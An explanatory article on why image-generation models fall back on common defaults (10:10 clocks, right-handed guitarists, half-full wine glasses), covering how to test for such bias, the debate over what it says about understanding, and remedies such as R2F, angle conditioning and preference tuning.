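A model that draws a right-handed guitarist when prompted for a left-handed one may have too strong a prior for the usual pose, be unable to draw the unusual one, or have misread the prompt. A correct picture is also ambiguous, because the model may be able to reverse any guitarist's pose or may have learned the left-handed pose only from photographs of Jimi Hendrix. One picture can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers need to compare sets of pictures made under different conditions.

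### Controls

The no-request control is a prompt that leaves the feature open. It lets researchers measure the default instead of assuming it, and see what the instruction changed. Most models in Cazzaniga's test defaulted to 10:10, but GPT 1.5 set none of its nine dials to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time. Wrong clocks from that model would need an explanation other than a 10:10 default.

Researchers should also check that the model can draw the ordinary version of a scene, because a model that draws swimming pools badly will also draw impossible ones badly. CF-World checks this by setting a minimum score for the ordinary picture. To choose that minimum, Lei and colleagues had people label whether the main subjects were recognisable in 150 ordinary pictures, many of them borderline. A threshold of 0.5 matched the labels for 94% of the pictures, compared with 83% at 0.4 and 86% at 0.6.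 Averaging the counterfactual scores of only the scenes that passed, instead of counting the others as zero, would stop failures on ordinary scenes from lowering the average.

A perfect score on unaltered pictures can be weak evidence of understanding. Vo and colleagues asked five vision-language models yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five were right about every unaltered picture but averaged only 25.1% on the altered ones, where the correct answer was "no". A model that always said "yes" would also get every unaltered picture right. Random guessing would give 50% on the altered pictures, so something must have pushed the models towards "yes", possibly the prior for four legs or a general tendency to agree. Asking "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" about the same pictures would separate the two, because the prior would then favour "no".

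Unusual versions are often harder as well as rarer, so the best comparisons use common and rare targets of equal difficulty. Examples are a guitarist and the mirror image of that guitarist, or ciphers with shifts of 3 and 2. For clocks, the mirror image of 10:10 is 1:50, but a model can produce 1:50 by drawing 10:10 with the hands swapped. The short hand then points at the 2 and the long hand just past the 10, which is close enough to count as correct under Cazzaniga's tolerances. Only about 5% of the dials in his test had swapped hands when the prompt gave the time in digits, so swaps could explain a low success rate at 1:50 but not a high one.

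A test should report the bias rate, which is how often a model gives the usual wrong answer, alongside accuracy because the two can move separately. Vo and colleagues found that Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini gave the usual number less often the longer they reasoned. Their accuracy rose to about 40% on the questions examined, then declined as they replaced the usual wrong answer with other wrong answers.

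A bias rate is stronger evidence of a default when more wrong answers are possible. A clock can show many wrong times, so a cluster of errors at 10:10 is strong evidence. But when the prompt asks for a left-handed guitarist, nearly every legible failure will show a right-handed one, whatever the cause, so the bias rate for handedness means little without the no-request control.

Rewording a prompt can help show whether the model misread it. If "left-handed guitarist" fails but "the right hand presses the strings against the neck" succeeds, the model can draw the pose and the problem was the first phrase. The longer description also adds information, though, so its success doesn't prove that the first phrase was misleading. If every wording fails, ambiguity is a less likely explanation.

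Researchers can also strengthen the prior while keeping everything else the same. Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to altered pictures, such as "Adidas" on a logo with four stripes, and accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. If the models were just unable to count stripes, the name should have made no difference.

The best way to test for inability is to make the request in another form, as Cazzaniga did with the drawn dials. For guitarists, one could attach a photograph of a right-handed player and ask for its mirror image. Madras and colleagues ran a related test in which image models completed half of an abstract pattern by reflecting it across a vertical line. The AI agent running the experiment had predicted, from a model's description of its own abilities, that gpt-image-2 would often fail on dense patterns and coloured backgrounds. In new tests, gpt-image-2 passed 99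 of 100, but it passed only 70 of 100 on columns of stacked letters and symbols. A model that can reflect patterns it has probably never seen has at least some of the geometric skill needed to draw a left-handed guitarist.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher requests 50 pictures each of a left-handed guitarist, a right-handed guitarist and a guitarist with no hand specified. People who don't know the prompts sort the pictures. The numbers in this example are made up.

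| Request | Left-handed player | Right-handed player | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | 10 | 36 | 4 |
| No hand specified | 2 | 47 | 1 |
| Right-handed | 0 | 49 | 1 |

The model followed the left-handed request in 10 of 50 pictures (20%). The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion that also works for small samples, is about 11% to 33%. Without an instruction, 4% of players were left-handed, with an interval of about 1% to 13%.

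The instruction therefore raised the share by 16 percentage points, with an interval of about 3 to 29 points. It clearly had an effect, but the size of that effect is very uncertain with only 50 pictures per prompt.

Comparing the odds with and without the instruction shows how strong it was relative to the default. When the prompt didn't specify a hand, right-handed players outnumbered left-handed ones by 23.5 to 1. When it asked for a left-handed player, the ratio was still 3.6 to 1. The request reduced the ratio by a factor of about 6.5, but a reduction of more than 23.5 times was needed to make a left-handed player the more likely result.

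The bias rate is 36 out of 50, or 72%. The four unclear pictures are failures too, but they don't count towards the rate because they don't show the common case.

The ten successes show that the model can sometimes draw left-handed guitarists, and the right-handed requests show that it can draw guitarists in general. The model is also very unlikely to be choosing between the two hands at random, since that would produce ten or fewer left-handed players out of 50 less than once in 10,000 experiments. The most plausible explanation is a strong right-handed default that the instruction weakens but usually doesn't overcome.

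Other results would suggest other causes:

| Left-handed players when the prompt asks for left, no hand, right (of 50 each) | Unclear pictures when it asks for left | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 0 | 35 | The model tries to reverse the pose but cannot draw it well |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | The words have no effect |
| 25, 25, 25 | 1 | The model can draw both poses but does not connect them with the words |
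| 1, 2, 30 | 1 | The model confuses the viewer's left with the player's |

The results in the second row could come from a model that cannot draw a left-handed player, or from one that can but gets nothing useful from the words. Attaching a mirrored photograph would help distinguish the two. If 45 of 50 pictures then showed left-handed players, the model could evidently draw the pose. If only two did, inability would be the better explanation, although the model might instead make poor use of attached pictures.

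The researcher should also examine the ten successes. If eight of the players resemble Hendrix, the model may have connected "left-handed guitarist" with one famous person. A request for a left-handed grandmother playing guitar in her kitchen would show whether the model can transfer the pose to someone else.

These intervals cover only the chance variation between pictures made with these three prompts. A different description of the guitarist could give a different success rate, so it would be better to spread the 50 pictures over several descriptions and use the same descriptions for each request. Using the same starting noise for all three requests would make the comparison more precise, but the commercial platforms in Cazzaniga's test don't let users control the noise.

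A complete failure on a small number of pictures is weak evidence. When the time was given in digits, Nano Banana Pro drew none of nine clocks correctly on one platform but three of 18 (17%) on the other. These results are consistent, because the 95% interval for zero successes out of nine extends to about 30%, compared with 7% for zero out of 50.

### Pitfalls

An AI judge may have the same bias as the model it is judging. In CF-World, two AI judges agreed with people less on counterfactual pictures whose prompts stated the result than on ordinary pictures. Agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.71 to 0.58 for Gemini-3-Pro and from 0.77 to 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-235B.

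Lei and colleagues told both judges that AI models often draw normal objects when the prompt asks for counterfactual ones. This warning should make a judge less likely to overlook a failure, but it might also lead the judge to see failures in successful pictures. Cazzaniga's blind reading avoids this problem.

A biased judge could change the guitarist results considerably. If it recognised only 60% of left-handed players and labelled the rest right-handed, the ten successes it recorded would correspond to about 17 real ones. The true success rate would then be 33% instead of 20%, and the true bias rate 59% instead of 72%.

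To check handedness labels, the researcher can mirror every picture and ask the judge again. Its answer should change each time, so if it calls both versions right-handed, at least one answer is wrong. A person should also check some of the pictures on which the AI judges agreed. Güzelant and colleagues had people read generated clocks and counted unreadable ones as incorrect. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a bias rate should keep unreadable clocks separate from clocks at 10:10.

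The ambiguity of "left" affects the judge as well as the image model. A researcher could ask the judge which edge of the picture the guitar's neck points to and whether the player faces the camera, instead of asking whether the guitarist is left-handed. The researcher could then use a fixed rule to work out the playing hand.

Selected examples are misleading even when each one is genuine. Suppose a model draws the requested left-handed guitarist 70% of the time, and 1,000 people each make four pictures. About eight people will get four right-handed players, and those eight have the most reason to post their results.

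Madras and colleagues distinguish between failure cases, which are individual bad outputs, and failure modes, which are patterns that also predict new outputs. In their handedness task, they compared several ways for an AI agent to find such patterns. For the five methods that used no statistical test, they estimated that 71% to 100% of the reported patterns were false. One method divided its pictures evenly among fixed categories and reported an average of 5.75 patterns per run, of which 0.35 held up on new pictures. Their own method, DISCO, reported an average of 13.3, of which 13.2 held up.

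DISCO tests each pattern on one or more rounds of new pictures. Each round gives an "e-value", which would average no more than 1 if the pattern were false. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the pattern is real. The method multiplies the e-values from successive rounds, so the product tends to grow large if the pattern is real but usually doesn't if it is false.

The e-value needed to accept a pattern rises with the number of patterns tested. To keep the expected share of false findings below 10% after testing 20 patterns, the basic form of the procedure needs an e-value of 200 to accept a single pattern. It can accept five patterns together if each has an e-value of at least 40. A user who tries 20 unusual requests and reports the one that failed most often hasn't corrected for the number of requests tried.

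Famous tests become less useful over time because developers can train on them. Someone has already fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw a full wine glass, according to a 2025 blog post by Daniil Pyatko that Cazzaniga cites. It is not publicly known whether the large companies have done the same, but a model trained this way could pass the wine-glass test and still be unable to draw a vase filled to the brim.

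Cazzaniga's three times are also public now, along with all his pictures and prompts. The licence forbids training AI models on the pictures, but a developer could make others with the same times. A later test should choose new times at random and include related objects that have not become famous tests, such as pressure gauges or compasses. If clocks improve but gauges do not, the developers have probably fixed a particular failure without improving the general skill.

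### Does a frequency effect show a lack of understanding?

Even a well-controlled test measures only what a model does. People who accept the same measurements disagree about what they imply.

Marcus and Davis take such failures as evidence that models lack understanding. Their essay *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) argued that GPT-3, an early language model, had learned how words relate to each other but not how they relate to the world. The same argument applies to pictures of objects with unusual parts. Someone who knows only what violins look like can draw an ordinary one as well as someone who knows what the bridge does, but only the second person can work out what happens to the strings if the bridge is missing. A test of whether a model understands violins therefore has to use unusual requests.

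Knowledge can be present in one part of a system and missing from another, which is a difficulty for this argument. ChatGPT correctly described Davis's violin without a bridge, but its image generator kept drawing the bridge. Marcus and Davis could reply that a correct sentence may also come from correlations between words. But they would then need to specify what counts as evidence of understanding, if neither correct sentences nor correct pictures of ordinary violins do.

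Later models pose a bigger problem, because Davis counted far fewer failures in 2025 than in 2024. If the failures showed a lack of understanding, the later successes should count as evidence of understanding, unless the developers had trained on those prompts or similar ones. They may have, since most of the prompts had been public since 2022. To keep the argument testable, Marcus and Davis would have to name in advance new requests that they expect the next models to fail.

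Their position would gain support if new models passed the well-known tests but failed equally difficult unpublished ones. Reliable success on randomly chosen requests would count against it. The two GPT 2.5 models provide some evidence against it because they drew every clock in Cazzaniga's test correctly from text, but this covers only three clock times.

McCoy and colleagues explain frequency effects through the problem that training pushes a model to solve, which they divide into the training task, the examples and the model's architecture. Knowing how common a sentence is helps a system predict the next word, and a system trained to do this will also rely on sentence frequency when it decodes a cipher. The strength of this account is that it predicts specific mistakes, such as "own" in place of "owl".

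They say that they do not aim to criticise language models. In their view, some abilities, such as decoding rot-13 at all, look more impressive given that these models are statistical next-word predictors. On this account, a frequency effect shows how training shaped the model but does not settle how much the model understands.

Marcus and Davis could accept all of this and say that McCoy and colleagues have explained why the models don't understand. Someone on the other side could object that predicting text doesn't rule out understanding it. The best predictor of text that contains coded messages would have to decode them correctly, however unlikely their content. So the training task alone doesn't make defaults override instructions, and imperfect learning or misleading examples must contribute. McCoy and colleagues' use of Bayes' rule already allows for this.

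One could test the frequency explanation directly by training two copies of a model on data that differ only in the share of left-handed guitarists. If the copy trained on more of them followed requests for left-handed guitarists more often, that would support the explanation. If large changes in the share made no difference, frequency would be the wrong explanation for the model's failure to follow these requests, regardless of whether it understands them.

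A third response is that people show similar effects. In *Language Models Show Human-like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues compared language models with people on logic problems. Both did better when the logically correct answer was also believable. For example, people are often less willing to accept the argument "all roses need water, and tulips need water, so some tulips are roses" than one with the same faulty form and a believable conclusion. Few would conclude from this that people cannot reason, so a model's preference for familiar answers is not enough to show that it cannot reason either.

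In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, Firestone (2020) distinguishes what a system knows or can do (competence) from what it does under particular conditions (performance). A person who sees an animal for a fifth of a second may miss its extra leg even though they can count to five. Firestone therefore recommends giving people and machines comparable limits, or adapting the task to each, before drawing conclusions about what either can do.

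The main objection is that similar errors can have different causes. People in Vo and colleagues' test rarely miscounted legs when they had two seconds to look, so their errors came mostly from a lack of time. That cannot explain the models' errors, because the models had the whole picture available. Telling the models to check their answers again, or to rely only on details in the picture, improved their accuracy only slightly.

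Defenders of the models can reply that time is the wrong kind of help. GPT-4 did much better at base-9 addition with worked examples, and MAI Image 2.5 drew every requested clock once it had a diagram. In both cases, poor performance had hidden an ability. But people can also use the distinction between competence and performance to excuse any failure, because they can always suppose that the right conditions would have revealed the ability. That argument is convincing only when somebody finds those conditions. Nobody has found them for Krea 2, which failed all nine times even with the diagram.

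People show frequency effects too, so such an effect doesn't prove that a model understands nothing, but this comparison isn't evidence that the model does understand. To compare image models with people, researchers could ask people to sketch a left-handed guitarist in ten seconds, and then again with as much time as they want. If many people drew the usual right-handed pose when hurried and corrected it later, while the models kept drawing it whatever help they received, the similarity would be superficial. If examples or diagrams corrected the models as reliably as extra time corrected people, it would be much harder to treat the models' errors as a sign that they, unlike people, lack understanding.

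## What reduces the bias?

For a user who wants a clock at 2:35, attaching a picture of the hands helps most, and describing them more carefully helps very little. Developers can change the model itself. One research group raised an old model's accuracy from under 1% to about 70% by giving it the angles of the hands as numbers. Each of these remedies works for the case it was designed for, but there is much less evidence about how it performs in other cases.

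### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt takes little effort, so most users try it first, but it has barely improved images of clocks. Cazzaniga found no gain from describing where each hand points. Güzelant and colleagues got the same result on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with phrases such as "the hour hand pointing just past 1 and the minute hand pointing at 3". Both hands were within 6 degrees of the target in 0.3% to 0.8% of pictures with these phrases, compared with 0.4% to 0.9% when the prompt just stated the time. Rapidata's *Fine-Tuning Stable Diffusion to Generate Full Wine Glasses*, a blog post from July 2025, reports that "filled to the brim" worked no differently from "completely full wine glass".

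Rewording helps somewhat more with odd combinations of an object and a feature. In *Rare-to-Frequent*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to paraphrase prompts such as "a hairy frog" to make them easier to draw. Stable Diffusion 3.0's average score over five kinds of unusual feature rose from 63 to 67 out of 100. Scores rose by 14 points for prompts about actions but fell by 11 for prompts about shapes. In CF-World, replacing an object's name with a description also brought only small gains.

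### A reference picture, or a part drawn by a program

Attaching a drawn dial raised the share of fully correct images in Cazzaniga's test by 37 percentage points compared with giving the time in digits. About four fifths of that gain came from models that had produced no fully correct image from digits. Luma Uni-1.1, for example, got none of nine images right with digits and eight with the dial, while Grok Imagine 2.0 got eight both ways. With a drawing, the model doesn't have to convert words into angles. The drawing doesn't change the model's default, so the next clock requested without one will probably show 10:10 again.

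The drawbacks are that somebody has to make the drawing and that some models copy its flat look. A short script can draw all 720 times correctly. The minute hand moves 6 degrees per minute, and the hour hand moves 30 degrees per hour plus half a degree per minute.

Asking a language model to program the whole clock is riskier. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?*, from January 2026, describes AI World Clocks, a website that has the major models write code for a clock. The results included numerals outside the dial and hands detached from the clock. Newer models may do better, but it is still worth checking the drawing before attaching it.

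People who run their own image model can add ControlNet, which makes the model follow the outlines of a drawing more strictly. To produce training pictures, Güzelant and colleagues drew clocks with a program, extracted their outlines and fed them to ControlNet. Stable Diffusion 3.5 then turned them into realistic clocks in 12 styles and kept the hands where they were, even though it is among the models that almost never drew the right time from text. The researchers discarded pictures with visible second hands, logos or poor quality but don't say how many, so the method's success rate is unknown.

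For handedness, a user can simply mirror a finished picture of a right-handed guitarist in any picture editor, provided it contains no lettering.

### Changing the prompt during generation

Anyone who runs an open diffusion model can also change the prompt between generation steps, without retraining. Park and colleagues do this in a method called Rare-to-Frequent, or R2F. A language model identifies rare combinations in the prompt and suggests a more common one with the same unusual feature, such as "a zebra-striped animal" for "a zebra-striped duck" or "a banana-shaped object" for "a banana-shaped car". The image model alternates between the common and rare versions during the early steps, then uses only the original prompt.

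The language model also rates how much fine detail the feature needs, and this rating determines when to drop the common version. In a 50-step run, the switch comes after 5 steps for the coarsest features and after 40 for the finest. Switching at a fixed step did worse overall. Shapes came out worse when the common version stayed too long, and textures came out worse when it was dropped too soon. This fits the account in which large forms settle early.

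Park and colleagues wrote 320 prompts with rare combinations, 40 of each kind. GPT-4o and ten people rated how well each picture matched its prompt. The ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 100, so a score of 50 does not mean that half the pictures were right. The table covers the prompts with a single object.

| Unusual feature | Original prompt (GPT-4o) | Paraphrased (GPT-4o) | R2F (GPT-4o) | Original prompt (people) | R2F (people) |
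|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property, such as a hairy frog | 49.4 | 64.4 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 86.3 |
| Shape, such as a banana-shaped apple | 76.3 | 65.6 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Texture, such as a tiger-striped lizard | 53.1 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 62.7 | 71.5 |
| Action, such as a yawning crab | 71.9 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 73.3 | 79.4 |
| Several at once | 65.0 | 65.6 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 |

Across all eight kinds of prompt, including those with several objects, R2F raised scores by an average of 14 points when GPT-4o rated the images but only 7 when people did. The human ratings are safer to rely on because GPT-4o also chose the common relatives that R2F uses. For actions, a simple paraphrase of the prompt scored higher than R2F. The test used 40 prompts of each kind and a single random seed, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

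The method increased the time to generate a picture from 20.0 to 20.6 seconds on the same hardware, not counting the language model's running time. A variant that also assigns each object to a region of the picture took 72 seconds.

Park and colleagues support the method with a proof for a much simplified case. They assume that the model's estimate of a rare combination is correct on average but very uncertain, because the training data contained few examples. Mixing in a related, common concept reduces the uncertainty, which helps if the uncertainty is large compared with the distance between the two concepts. The proof therefore addresses uncertainty about hairy frogs, which is not quite the same problem as a bias towards smooth ones.

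R2F also needs a related, more common subject that has the unusual feature. Many animals are hairy, but it is hard to think of a common object that would help a model place a clock's hands at 2:35.

*DCR* (2026) instead pushes the picture away from the default. For "a snowy beach", one would drop "snowy" and find the direction in which the rest of the prompt steers the picture. The method then removes the part of the guidance that points in that direction. *DCR* reports better matches to rare prompts with no loss of visual quality. The method should help most where the model has learned what the unusual word means. If the model hasn't learned what "2:35" means, it steers the picture the same way with or without it, and the method can't correct the default.

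An earlier paper, *Generating Images of Rare Concepts Using Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, kept the prompt the same and selected the starting noise. It used a small set of reference pictures to find noise from which an unchanged model drew rare things correctly, so the model could already draw at least those things.

### Reasoning and better captions

Some models, such as BAGEL-CoT, write out a plan before they draw. BAGEL-CoT scored higher than BAGEL on CF-World's impossible scenes, but also on its ordinary ones, so part of the gain is not specific to unusual requests. Clearer evidence comes from a smaller experiment by Lei and colleagues, in which the two models scored 0.97 and 0.98 on pairs of concepts that often occur together. On rare pairs, BAGEL-CoT scored 0.90 and BAGEL 0.83, so planning roughly halved the drop in score between common and rare pairs. The experiment covered only these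 two models and 113 pairs of concepts. Writing a plan also adds time to every picture.

Better captions would address the problem earlier, since stray words in the invented clock collection's captions were enough to mislead even a perfect learner. Measuring how generated captions affect a model's handling of unusual requests would require training the same model twice on the same pictures, once with the web captions and once with the generated ones.

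An experiment by Park and colleagues illustrates how poor the old captions are. They counted which words follow "bearded" in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures. The most common was "man", followed by "dragon", "collie" and "iris", since bearded dragons are popular pets and bearded irises are garden flowers. When R2F took its common relatives directly from such counts, its score for properties fell from 89.4 to 81.3.

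### Giving the model angles instead of words

Güzelant and colleagues (November 2026) made the biggest change to what the model receives. In the four pretrained models that got under 1% of the clocks right, the hands were off by about 90 degrees on average. Random hands would give the same average error, but these were not random. In a separate count, 10:10 made up 26.2% of the readable clocks from Flux.1, 33.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 48.0% from Flux.2 (1,000 pictures each), and 47.0% from Google's Nano Banana (100 pictures).

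Their own model, built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, receives the sine and cosine of each hand's angle instead of a written time. At 2:35 the hour hand is 77.5 degrees past the 12 and the minute hand 210 degrees, so the pairs are (0.98, 0.22) and (−0.50, −0.87). A small network turns these four numbers into two artificial words, which go in front of "hour hand" and "minute hand" in the prompt before the text encoder processes it. Training adjusts only the small network and some additions to the part of the model that generates the image.

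During training, boxes around the hands link each word to the hand it refers to. The researchers loosened or removed the boxes in some examples so that users would not have to supply them, since a box would already show where the hand goes.

The second round of training aimed to reduce swapped hands. The model predicted the noise in the same picture twice, once with the two words in the correct order and once with them reversed. The training penalized the model unless the correct order improved the prediction more than the reversed order did.

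The researchers then left out or replaced one ingredient at a time. The table gives the share of clocks with both hands within 6 degrees, as read by GPT-5.6 and by the specialised clock reader of Yang, Xie and Zisserman. The last column gives the share of results within a tenth of the target for a sister model that draws a requested fraction of a round object, such as a pizza.

| Version | Clocks, GPT-5.6 | Clocks, specialised reader | Fractions |
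|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.8% | 77.7% | 89.5% |
| No penalty for swapped hands | 66.8% | 65.6% | not used |
| Boxes never loosened | 20.3% | 23.5% | 80.7% |
| No boxes | 9.4% | 10.2% | 88.5% |
| Angles sorted into fixed classes | 42.9% | 54.9% | 72.8% |
| Angles as plain numbers | 0.2% | 0.9% | 85.7% |
| Artificial words added after the text encoder | 0.0% | 0.5% | 69.3% |

The full method scored 63.1% when Claude Opus 5, a third reader, read the clocks, and 75.3% when people read 100 of them. Fine-tuning on the same pictures with the time given in words stayed below 1%.

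Fractions needed fewer ingredients than clocks, which needed nearly all of them. The model can confuse a clock's two hands, whereas the slice showing a fraction always starts at 12 o'clock and only its end moves. Fractions are also easier to get right by chance, since the pretrained models got about 20% of them right while hardly responding to the request.

These figures come from a single training run. Over three runs of the same training procedure, the specialised reader's accuracy averaged 72.4% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points, and the runs differed especially in how often they swapped the hands. A developer who repeated the training could easily get an accuracy of 60%.

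The clocks did not obviously look worse. When 33 people compared the new model's pictures with those of the four pretrained models, they picked the new model's clock as the best-looking in 50.3% of cases, and Flux.1 came second with 26.9%. The main drawbacks are that the method needs a training set with exactly known angles and a separately trained model for each kind of quantity.

### Rewarding full glasses

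Few photographs of completely full wine glasses exist to train on, so Rapidata had Stable Diffusion generate pictures in pairs, asked a judge which was better, and trained the model towards the preferred ones. The same kind of preference tuning may strengthen a default when raters like familiar pictures, but here they were told to value an unfamiliar one.

The judges followed a ranked list of criteria: exactly one glass, seen from the side, with the whole bowl visible, full, and containing wine. Fullness came fourth because the model often failed the first three before this training. Training used 12,800 pairs. One version used about 25,600 human answers, which cost roughly $100, and another used GPT-4o, which cost roughly $130.

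Both versions appeared to move towards full glasses in the pictures that Rapidata shows, but Rapidata does not report what share of the glasses were full. It measured which version people preferred, and late in training they chose the one with human feedback in about 60% to 70% of comparisons. Rapidata sells human feedback, so it had an interest in that result, but it also found that GPT-4o, the other judge, failed to detect when a glass ran past the edge of the picture. The model trained on GPT-4o's answers began to draw such glasses.

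Training without the list of criteria collapsed with either judge. A run with another training method produced glasses filled to the brim, but the wine looked more like beer. Perhaps full glasses of beer were easier for the model to generate, since beer glasses are usually full.

### Does a remedy reach beyond its own case?

A remedy that removed the bias would help with requests nobody had prepared for, and it would leave ordinary pictures alone. The evidence on these two points is uneven:

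| Remedy | Who can use it | New targets | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn reference | Users of tools that accept pictures | Needs a new drawing each time | Some models copy the drawing's style |
| R2F | Anyone running an open diffusion model | Works on prompts it was never trained on | Slightly better |
| Angles as artificial words | Developers | New styles, objects and fractions | Whole objects may lose most of their area |
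| Preference tuning on wine glasses | Developers | No test reported | No test reported |

R2F has the best record on ordinary requests. Park and colleagues also tested it on an existing set of 2,400 prompts, of which GPT-4 classified only 17% as rare. Scores rose by about one point on average and did not fall in any of the six categories.

Güzelant and colleagues tested new targets most thoroughly. Accuracy was about the same for eight styles of clock that had not appeared in training. For fractions it was 88.8% on new kinds of object and 84.9% on new values, so the model had learned something about circles in general, not just the training examples. The result for clock times between the quarter hours is less clear. The specialised reader marked 77.6% of these pictures correct, as good as before, but GPT-5.6 marked 50.7% correct and Claude Opus 5 46.7%. The 6-degree tolerance lets the minute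 hand be off by only one minute, so the two general models may have marked correct pictures wrong by misreading, for example, 7:17 as 7:15. People did not check these pictures.

The repair in the same model also sometimes damaged the common case. A full circle and an empty one have the same sine and cosine, so a request for a whole pizza sometimes produced a thin slice. Adding the fraction as a plain number fixed the whole pizza but made very small slices much too large. These errors matter less because the original model is unchanged and a developer could switch off the additions to it.

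The wine-glass results don't show how the training affected other requests. A model trained 12,800 times on one request might fill every glass, including one on a restaurant table that should be a third full. It might equally have learned nothing about filling vases and buckets. Generating images of all three before and after training would have taken little effort.

None of these experiments included left-handed guitarists. The angle method has no obvious use for them, since handedness is not a quantity. A mirrored reference picture could work, and so could preference tuning if the model draws left-handed players often enough for the judges to have some to choose.

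### Why do the best models of 2026 succeed?

The two GPT 2.5 models drew every clock time Cazzaniga requested, but his test cannot show why because the platforms reveal too little about the models and how they handle prompts.

The models that reliably draw a requested time still often default to 10:10 when the prompt doesn't give one. On Higgsfield, Seedream 5 Pro and Nano Banana 2.1 each set 46 of 54 dials to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet they got 18 and 16 of 18 images right when the prompt gave the time in digits. Even GPT 2.5 Flare set 20 of 54 dials to 10:10 when no time was given. The developers' changes seem to have improved instruction following more than they reduced the default.

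Lei and colleagues guess that closed commercial models do better on impossible scenes because of large amounts of high-quality training data and improvements in design. They also credit large text encoders for FLUX.2-dev's lead over several other open models. A large text encoder cannot be enough for clocks, since the related models Flux.2 Pro and Flux.2 Max ignored every written time. Training data is a plausible explanation, but outsiders can hardly check it because the carefully selected examples used for fine-tuning are often private, as *Fine-T2I* (2026) points out.

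The developers may have trained on many artificial clock images with correct captions. Text fine-tuning failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1, but that doesn't rule this out, because the model was old and was fine-tuned on about 14 pictures for each minute mark on the dial. Alternatively, a language model may plan the picture, or even draw the dial with a program and pass the drawing on as a hidden reference.

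Cazzaniga's published readings could narrow this down a little. Under his stricter limits, many of the images made from digits no longer counted as correct, while most of those made with a drawn dial still did. If the GPT 2.5 models worked from a hidden drawing, nearly all their clocks should pass those limits too. If many failed, the models more likely estimated the hand positions without one.
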